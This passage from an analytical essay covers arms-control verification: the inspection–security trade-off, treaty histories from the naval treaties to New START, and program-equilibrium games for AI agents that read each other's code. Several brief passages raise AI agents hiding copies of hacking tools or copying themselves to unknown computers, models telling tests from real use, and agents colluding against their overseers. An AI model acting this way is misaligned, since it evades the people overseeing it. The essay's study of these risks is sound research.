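How much inspection B can accept depends on how much war value each gain in detection transfers to A. Suppose A can detect 20% of B's failed attempts to cheat from outside, and each further ten percentage points of detection transfers 0.1 of war value from B to A. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, inspection can support a deal when A detects between 55% and 81% of failures. Below 55% B would cheat, and above 81% A would attack. If each ten points transfers 0.2 instead, deterring B requires a detection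 rate of at least 64%, but A would attack above 51%, so no level of inspection works.

Inspection is meant to make B's promise to disarm believable, but it can also give A information that A can't credibly promise not to use, even if A sincerely wants only to check that B has disarmed. This is another commitment problem, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it is the basic one. B could let A see what it has at any time, but it refuses because A can't commit to not taking advantage.

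Inspection can also weaken B's bargaining position. In the earlier example, A didn't know whether B's chance of winning was 0.4 or 0.6, so a cautious A offered 48. If an inspector discovered that the chance was 0.4, A could cut the offer to 32.

A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating. In the model, B stays closed when there is no deal, even though A already knows B is arming, because openness would only help A in a fight. Coe and Vaynman apply the same reasoning to Iraq, which obstructed inspectors before the 2003 war although it no longer had weapons of mass destruction.

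### If inspection gave nothing else away

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could see whether B was arming but learn nothing else of military use, some deal would always be possible, however great B's temptation to cheat. Their proof does not require detection to be perfect.

Surprisingly, a deal can hold even with a rival that could quickly build a decisive weapon. The argument is that the danger exists with or without a deal. If A sees B's cheating as soon as it starts, both arm as fast as they would have without a deal, so signing gives B no head start. Both prefer to keep the deal because it spares them the losses of a contest.

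The result differs from the example because B can do less before A reacts. In the example, A attacks before B has tried even once if there is no deal. Under a deal, B gets one attempt before A can respond, and once its chance of success passes 32%, that attempt is worth the risk even if A is certain to detect it. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so a single attempt has little chance of success and costs little. Suppose the chance is 5% and the rest of the example is unchanged. Without a deal, A would now put up with B's attempts instead of attacking, and could expect about 6.3. That leaves at most 3.7 to reward B for complying, but A still needs to detect only about 16% of failed attempts in each period.

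That assumption is reasonable for a nuclear weapons programme that takes years, but less safe for AI agents. An agent that had kept a hidden copy of a hacking tool might need only minutes to restore it, and its rival would have to notice and respond in that time. The theorem would then provide little reassurance, even if inspectors could keep every other secret.

The result also requires that A can get as close to certainty as it likes if B gives it enough access. For a state, such access could mean letting inspectors go anywhere at any time without notice. It is less clear what full access would mean for an agent that can copy itself to computers its rival doesn't know about.

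Three simplifications also make a deal easier to reach. A learns at once when B has armed, so B can't build a secret arsenal and wait for a good moment to use it. There are no false alarms, so A never punishes B for arming when B has kept its word. And both sides know all the numbers, including each other's strength, which removes the uncertainty that led A to gamble on a low offer. Relaxing any of these would probably make agreement harder, but rivals could still solve the problem of secret arming if they can check for it without seeing everything else.

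### Making inspection less revealing

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what inspectors are looking for. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Production takes place slowly in a few large plants, so inspectors can check it without seeing much of a country's defences. Turning the material into weapons is quick, could happen at many military bases, and can look like testing ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to see much more.

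How much inspection a rival can accept also depends on what else inspectors could see. A state with a free press and privately owned nuclear plants has less to lose from a visit than one whose army runs the plants and whose government hides the condition of its economy. An AI agent that kept everything on one set of computers would be more like the second state. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of checking that a state has not trained an AI model above an agreed size. Inspectors might ask about the state's chips, their connections and the traffic between them, and the answers could reveal how quickly it can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

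Nuclear inspectors already work under rules that limit what they can learn. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists some of them. The host country inspects the inspectors' equipment when it arrives and escorts them throughout the visit. Covers hide the shape of missile warheads, and video cameras don't send live pictures abroad. The paper also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, as saying that there had been no substantiated leak of its confidential inspection data since 1970 and that no government under inspection had complained of one. That is encouraging, but the agency is reporting on itself, and an international body has less use for the secrets than a rival would.

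Vaynman (2021) warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve monitoring without making agreements easier to reach. Daley explains that this applies to AI because a system that can spot a forbidden training run in a set of records can also use them to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. B also has to consider what A's future systems might infer from records that A collects today. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both the detection rate and A's war value, and whether a deal becomes easier depends on which rises faster.

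Daley expects these effects to reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads B to restrict access, which leaves A in doubt. Opponents of the deal within A then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes B more afraid of spying. Daley proposes letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Software agents may have better ways than people to prove one fact while hiding the rest, but he calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

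Rivals can also tolerate a worse trade-off if the alternative to a deal is bad enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is pessimistic about AI arms control in general, because military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. But it argues that states could still agree to limit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without an ideal trade-off. The model also allows this. If war is worth 5 to A and 2.5 to B, so that it destroys a quarter of the total instead of 15%, the detection rate needed without inspectors falls from 49% to 24%. Inspection could then raise A's war value by up to 1.5, instead of 0.6, before A would rather attack.

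How much inspection is acceptable is partly a political judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that each number reflected how much doubt the government would accept, rather than a seismologist's assessment. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

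Doubt about a rival's intentions can also help the two sides reach a deal. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes new ones more likely. A state that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement. If a change of leaders or a domestic crisis in the rival state makes it less sure, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with intensive inspection in case the rival still intends to cheat. She thinks such doubt probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

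## What does the history of verified disarmament show?

If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals should agree to limit weapons that each side can monitor from outside, or that inspectors can check without learning much else. They look for this pattern in three rivalries: the great powers between the world wars, the United States and the Soviet Union, and the United States and Iraq. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important but not necessarily typical, and they are a fairly easy test because Coe and Vaynman chose them for their own theory. Two other cases, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the New START treaty, fit the theory less well.

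### Warships and missile silos

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' large warships. Nobody sent inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. A navy might make a ship slightly too heavy without being caught, but the British Admiralty thought that any large excess would soon be discovered. The limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They collapsed after Japan openly gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and monitoring could not have prevented that.

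The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that built airliners could soon build bombers, and a country with conscription had a reserve of trained men however small its army was. Inspectors could have dealt with these problems, since they had closely supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and even the French admitted that the supervision worked. But Germany had to accept inspectors because it had lost the war, and the governments in these talks could refuse them.

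Britain was free to refuse inspection, and it did. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the Admiralty considered this acceptable only because other countries didn't know. Ministers worried about what friends would learn, as well as rivals. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors might have shown France that the promise was worth very little. The United States similarly feared what Japan would learn about its defences in the Philippines.

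Satellites later made it possible to verify limits on missiles, as spies had for battleships. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their long-range missile forces but did not reach an agreement. In May 1972 they signed SALT I, which included a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to better satellites. That is plausible, since missile silos are large and don't move, but the Soviet Union had also largely caught up with the American arsenal by 1972, which must have made a freeze easier for it to accept.

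In both cases the competition moved to whatever the treaty left out, so limiting the weapons that are easiest to count may not limit the ones that matter most. Governments spent less on large warships but kept arming in other ways. SALT I did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both sides later added more.

The United States also continued with arms control after catching the Soviet Union cheating. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed together with SALT I. The treaty survived, and the two sides negotiated new agreements during the dispute, which lasted until 1989. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a detected violation ends the deal. Real governments can complain, wait or respond in proportion, and from 1972 US-Soviet treaties set up joint commissions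 for such disputes. These options make an agreement sturdier but the penalty for a small violation less certain.

### How inspection became acceptable

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night. Satellites might lose track of them, so the ban needed inspectors.

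In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the Americans wanted to find weaknesses in its other weapons. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections.

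The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan. The main difficulty on the Soviet side was a factory at Votkinsk. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, it made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, a slightly larger missile that the treaty allowed. An SS-20 might leave the factory hidden inside an SS-25. The Americans devised a sensor for the exit that could tell whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The sensor would not catch every violation, but it was sufficient and revealed far less than free access would have.

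Soviet leaders changed their minds as well. Memoirs and Politburo records suggest they concluded that the military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would matter little in a war. Even so, verification remained difficult until late in the talks. Vaynman describes a meeting in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987 at which it topped the list of unsettled questions that advisers brought to President Reagan.

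The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. US inspectors watched each Soviet elimination, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides had carried out 1,391 inspections by the time the right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counts 851 US inspections at 133 sites in the former Soviet Union and 540 inspections by the other side at 31 American sites.

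Short-notice visits must have made up less than a quarter of the American inspections. International Information Programs, a US government information service, gives each side's quota as 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, a total of 185. The rest were inspections of other kinds, such as checking that missiles had been destroyed.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the deal became possible once both sides thought inspection would do them little harm. That harm can look small in hindsight because both sides accepted inspection, so the best evidence for this explanation is the records of what officials feared beforehand. Those records can't rule out Vaynman's later explanation, that uncertainty about a changing rival made the deal worth trying. The Soviet reassessment came with a new leader, so both explanations fit, and one treaty isn't enough to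 tell which is right.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty forbade.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

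The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, partly through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes involved, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the convention took effect.

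Biological weapons programs were hard for outsiders to detect because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a laboratory looks much the same from above in either case. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, a ban with such poor monitoring and no inspectors should not have been possible. One reason states agreed to it anyway is that the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons, saw little military use for biological ones, and thought it had little to lose if others cheated. The theory explains whether states complied better than it explains why they signed. Vaynman's count of arms control agreements includes this one, so it overstates how much disarmament took place.

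This is probably the closest of these cases to disarmament between AI agents, since a hacking program is even easier to hide than a laboratory.

### Iraq and the promise not to punish

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which forbade Iraq to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 km. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected most of these programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear one. The resolution made relief from severe economic sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation.

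Iraq destroyed its weapons, many of them in secret, and destroyed records too. Its leaders hoped that inspectors would find nothing and leave quickly, but Iraq later could not prove that it had disarmed. It kept blocking inspectors from some sites, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed.

One explanation is that Saddam Hussein could not commit to staying disarmed. Just after the war he ordered work on uranium enrichment to resume, then changed his mind, and he hid most of the biological programme until 1995. American investigators later concluded that he had meant to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. He still had the scientists to do it, and lifting sanctions would have given him the money. Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had stopped trying to rearm.

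Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, puts more of the blame on a promise that Washington could not make. A threat works only if the target believes it will escape punishment by giving in. Suppose A threatens B with a punishment that would cost B an amount *s*. B expects the punishment with probability *t* if it refuses and *r* if it complies, and complying costs it *c*. B should comply only if

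(*t* − *r*)*s* > *c*.

If *s* is 20, *c* is 8, *t* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2, complying reduces B's expected punishment by 14, which is more than the 8 it gives up. If B thinks A would still punish it 60% of the time after it complied, complying reduces the expected punishment by only 6, so B refuses. If B expects the same punishment whatever it does, a harsher punishment gives it no more reason to comply.

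Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise not to carry it out less believable. In early 2003, for example, the Pentagon told the White House that the troops it had sent to the Gulf could not stay ready for war through the summer heat. Their presence made the threat to invade convincing, but it also gave the United States a reason to invade soon, whatever Iraq did.

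The book's Iraq chapter, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, draws on Saddam's recordings of his own meetings, which American-led forces captured in 2003. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and got "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that sanctions would end at once, but they continued. Saddam later told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

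American officials gave Saddam Hussein good reason to doubt that disarming would end sanctions. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to overthrow him. Iraq had announced that August that it would stop cooperating with the weapons inspectors. They left on 16 December, the day before American and British air strikes began.

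Iraq also found that telling the truth could increase suspicion. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had helped to run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq didn't know how much he would reveal, so it moved boxes of documents to his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to tell the truth, but at the time the disclosures convinced Western analysts that Iraq was very good at hiding things. A side that expects this reaction will admit only what its rival already knows, as Iraq had mostly done until then.

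Pauly suggests three remedies:

- The side making threats can separate its demands, so that each concession earns some relief. France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions on Iraq in stages, but the United States and Britain held out for complete disarmament first.
- It can show that it controls anyone else who might carry on the punishment. The Clinton administration would have had trouble doing this, because Congress was hostile to any relief.
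- It can tell the other side what it already knows, so that a confession gives nothing new away.

Washington also could not promise to ignore what inspectors happened to see. While it demanded inspections, it was helping Iraqis who were trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it thoroughly would have shown his enemies how to reach him.

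Coe and Vaynman disagree with Debs and Monteiro and think that enough inspectors could still have settled the question. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, which established the facts after the invasion. This shows that the truth could be discovered, but Saddam had already fallen by then, so it doesn't show that he could have let anyone discover it without endangering his regime.

The two explanations of the failure are compatible, because a deal would have needed promises from both sides. The chapter makes its strongest claim about the years from 1993 to 1998. Before then, Saddam was keeping open the option of rebuilding his weapons, and afterwards the United States wanted him gone whether or not he complied. Pauly concedes that the theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors back in late in 2002, when he had little reason to expect relief. The recordings are unusually good evidence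 of why he resisted, but they can't show that he would have stayed disarmed if sanctions had ended.

The lesson for two AI agents is that the stronger one has to bind itself too, because a weak agent gains nothing by proving that it has disarmed if its rival would punish it anyway.

### New START runs out

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could keep covered. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) quotes State Department figures showing that the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023.

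The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. It cited American hostility over the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

Later events give a rough measure of how useful the inspections had been. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, but finds that it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Intelligence alone could rule out a large breach but could not provide a reliable count of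 the warheads inside the missiles. A few extra warheads hardly matter when each side is allowed 1,550, but they would matter under a complete ban.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, without inspections, and the United States never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States objected to the treaty because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China. NTI's *The End of New START* cites Pentagon estimates that China has just over 600 warheads, almost three times as many as in 2020, and is on course for 1,000 by 2030. China says the two larger powers must cut their arsenals first.

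Fear of what inspectors might learn seems to have had little to do with this failure, since the two sides had let each other's inspectors in for nine years. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty. The second is a problem of shifting power caused by a country outside the agreement. Two rivals can monitor each other well and still find a limit unacceptable if a third is growing stronger and hasn't signed. The same problem could arise sooner among several AI agents, or if new ones appear every few months.

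New START also left both sides able to rearm quickly. It did not limit or track warheads once they had been taken off missiles, so each side could keep a reserve. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, warned the Senate in February 2026 that if the United States began putting warheads back on its missiles, Russia could quickly outpace it. The INF Treaty was harder to reverse because both sides destroyed the missiles it banned.

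Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. In December there were still no negotiations on a new treaty.

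## Can agents that read each other's code bind themselves to disarm?

Inspectors can count a government's missiles but can't read its intentions. Software agents might be able to read each other's intentions, because a program's code determines what it will do. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied players who delegate their decisions to programs that can read each other's code. In theory, such programs can carry out agreements that ordinary players would break.

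### A game in which both sides stay armed

Suppose A and B are evenly matched and dispute a prize worth 100. Each decides once whether to disarm, without seeing the other's choice. Staying armed costs 10. If both make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one disarms, the armed agent can cut the other's share to 8, as in the first example of a failed disarmament deal, and keep 92, or 82 after paying for its arms. The table gives A's result first.

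| | B disarms | B stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 50, 50 | 8, 82 |
| A stays armed | 82, 8 | 40, 40 |

A does better by staying armed whatever B does. It gets 82 instead of 50 if B disarms, and 40 instead of 8 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both stay armed and get 40, although each would get 50 if both disarmed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to disarm doesn't help, because either side gains 32 by breaking its promise.

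### Matching copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action for the player who submitted it. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

In the disarmament game, Tennenholtz's program would disarm if the other program were an exact copy of itself, and stay armed otherwise. If both agents submit it, both disarm and each gets 50. A can break its promise only by submitting a different program, and B's program would then stay armed, leaving A with at most 40.

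A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an added comment, which doesn't change what a program does, would make the other side defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Two companies that independently wrote programs with the same peaceful rule would end up armed against each other. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to write it in advance and revise it after every software update.

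### Proving that the other side will disarm

A sturdier program checks what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. Barasz and colleagues studied one they call FairBot, which here would disarm only if it could prove from the other program's text that the other would disarm too. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed a version that checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and stays armed if it finds none that works. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, no rival can trick it into disarming alone.

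When two of these programs meet, they cooperate and disarm, provided they search long enough for a proof. This is hard to guess. Each will disarm if it can prove that the other will, which is consistent with both disarming and with both staying armed, and the searches seem to depend on each other in an endless circle. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% predicted that they would defect.

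The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a statement has a proof, the statement is true. Then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs disarm". The programs' rules make both disarm if there is a short enough proof of this statement, so the theorem applies and the proof exists.

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, that means "if Ψ has a proof, both programs disarm". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
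2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then "both programs disarm" has one too, because it follows from Ψ and the fact that Ψ has a proof.
3. Both programs would find that proof and disarm. So if Ψ has a proof, both disarm. But that is exactly what Ψ means, so this reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and both programs disarm.

The same theorem can also produce the opposite result. Critch and colleagues show that when two programs that disarm unless they can prove the other will stay armed face each other, and both search long enough, each finds that proof and stays armed. This happens even though their rule seems friendlier, since it makes disarming the default.

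Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when the suspicious program meets the trusting one, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are mirror images, so swapping "disarm" and "stay armed" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The programs must therefore make opposite choices. Since no opponent can exploit the suspicious program, it stays armed while the trusting one disarms. In the example, the suspicious program gets 82 and the trusting one gets 8.

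Critch and colleagues think human institutions could use the same logic. Two organisations could each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, inspect each other's rules and staff, and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would be a self-fulfilling prediction rather than a contract. They also warn that institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well might stop once they become transparent. Rivals would therefore do well to settle their policies before letting each other inspect them.

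Programs that rely on proofs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, a stricter program that stays armed against a rival that would disarm unconditionally. An agent that disarmed unconditionally to set a good example would get 50 against FairBot but only 8 against PrudentBot.

The main difficulty is finding the proofs, because the time needed to check every possible proof grows exponentially with the permitted length. Critch and colleagues note, however, that programs could start with a proof their designers already know. A more serious problem for AI agents is that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

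### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. In this game, it would disarm immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program's response to it and copy the result. If both agents submit this program, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on, until one disarms without running another simulation. With ε at 0.05, this takes 19 simulations on average. Each earlier program copies the result of its simulation, so both agents disarm. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

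The drawback is a small risk, ε, of disarming in front of a rival that never will. When ε is 0.05, a rival that always stays armed gets 42.1 on average, less than the 50 it would get by cooperating. The rival does better by cheating only if ε is above about 0.24.

Simulation suits neural networks better than proof does, because running a network is easier than proving things about it. But if the program can tell a simulation from the real decision, it could disarm in the simulation and stay armed in reality. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to a familiar problem in AI testing, which is that a test deters bad behaviour only if the model can't tell the test from real use.

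With three agents, each program has to run two others, each of which may run two more. If ε, the chance that a program acts without running any others, is small, the simulations multiply faster than they stop. Running only one rival, chosen at random, doesn't work either, because if A's simulation shows C staying armed, A can't tell whether C is cheating or punishing B for cheating. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix how deep the simulations go. They also prove that, without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. To use this method, rival agents would need a source of random numbers that none of them could manipulate.

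Reading a rival's code has been difficult in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models may be better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that the best model they tested was right over 80% of the time about whether a program would keep cooperating.

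### Too many possible agreements

Mutual disarmament is only one of the outcomes that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", which says that an outcome can be a program equilibrium if the players can produce it by some choice of strategies, which may involve chance, and if it gives each player at least what that player could get when the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. In this game that minimum is 40, since the worst B can do to A is to stay armed, and A can then get 40 by staying armed too.

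The proof extends the exact-copy idea. Everyone submits the same program, which contains the agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If one player submits something else, the other programs carry out that player's punishment. The theorem is named after a result about repeated games. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), patient players in those games can reach a similarly wide range of outcomes. Programs make this possible in a game played only once.

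The theorem therefore allows lopsided agreements. Suppose B always disarms while A keeps its arms with probability 0.2. A then gets 56.4 on average and B gets 41.6. B would prefer equal terms, but if A has submitted a program that accepts only this deal, B can get only 40 by refusing it. Both agents staying armed is still an equilibrium. If B's program ignores A's and always stays armed, A can do no better than to stay armed too.

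The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games their programs leave the players with a bargaining problem and no way to solve it. If A's program accepts only the deal worth 56.4 to A and B's program accepts only equal terms, both stay armed, so the ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict.

Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence about which equilibrium might emerge. They simulated populations of eight simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Programs that scored above average became more common. Equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation all existed, but every population reached full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This result is encouraging, but it depends on which programs the researchers included, and two powerful agents negotiating once would have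 no earlier attempts to learn from.

### Showing secrets only to programs that can't exploit them

In Coe and Vaynman's account of inspection, B keeps inspectors out because A can't promise not to use what they find. A could make that promise if it could submit a binding program. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies programs that choose both what to reveal and what to do based on the other side's program.

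In the main example, a country may be weak or strong, and one of two sites is vulnerable. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the vulnerable site but lose more from attacking the other, so it won't guess. An inspector measuring the country's strength would also discover which site is vulnerable, so even a strong country refuses inspection. Without knowing the country's strength, the rival may gamble on a low offer, which leads to war if the country is strong.

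With conditional disclosure, the country's program reveals its secrets only to a program that will offer the agreed division and leave the weak point alone. It punishes any other program and tells it nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting. Programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce, including any that wastes nothing, as long as each player, knowing only its own secrets, expects at least as much as it would get under punishment.

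Conditional disclosure would help in the earlier example of hidden strength, where A thought B was weak with probability 0.7. A's best offer was 32, which gave it 57.2 on average with a 30% risk of war. Now suppose A's program commits to giving B 34 if B proves to be weak and 50 if it proves to be strong. B gets 2 more than before whether it is weak or strong, and A's average rises to 61.2, because they no longer risk a war that would destroy 20.

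By the same reasoning, a binding program would ease the transparency–security trade-off. In one of the earlier cases, inspectors had to detect at least 64% of B's failed attempts to cheat to deter cheating, but A would attack if they learned enough to detect more than 51%. If A's program rules out such an attack, the upper limit disappears and a deal becomes possible. The program would have to remain binding for as long as the information was useful, which could be years if it revealed a weakness in B's defences.

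DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that an agent can withhold a secret but can't fake one. They also point out that an agent's code may contain its secrets, so showing the code reveals them. One remedy is to keep the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Another is for both agents to put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

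DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's method so that programs don't have to match exactly. The adapted program occasionally reveals its secrets unconditionally, and might do so to a cheat. If the chance of this is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. But the theorem doesn't limit how much the victim loses, so an agent with one fatal weakness might reasonably refuse even a 1% risk. They describe their framework as an ideal that no present institution or AI system can meet.

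### Seeing only part of the code

Rivals would probably not show each other everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each program the other side might have submitted, instead of the submitted program itself. A cautious program then cooperates only if the other side's program is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with.

Partial transparency can be provably useless. If each agent could always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its rival, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so both agents stay armed. Each program can respond only to what it observes, and nothing it observes depends on what the other will actually do.

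With less than full transparency, cooperation in their experiments appeared suddenly as transparency rose. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program that a signal removes. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, and signals reflected how the other program behaves, no equilibrium included cooperation at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 when programs required only 50% confidence, and when they required certainty, only full transparency was enough. These figures depend partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

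The thresholds come from eight very short programs, so we can't infer much from them about how much of a large AI system a rival would need to see. The theorem is more useful here, because the rival needs the visible code to settle whether the agent keeps its weapons. An agent could reveal 99% of its code and still hide the 1% that determines this.

Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents cooperating against the people who oversee them, and suggest controlling how much the agents can learn about each other. This conflicts with using transparency for disarmament, because whatever helps two agents trust each other to disarm may also help them collude.

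### What the programs must control

In theory, binding programs remove the commitment problem, even when power is shifting. In an earlier example, B's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and A preferred to attack because a stronger B would not keep a promise to give A 50 a year. A program that divided the income permanently could bind B to that promise. A would get 50 a year instead of the 48 it expects from fighting, and B would get 50 instead of 32. Binding programs don't determine which division the agents should choose, and they work only if three assumptions hold.

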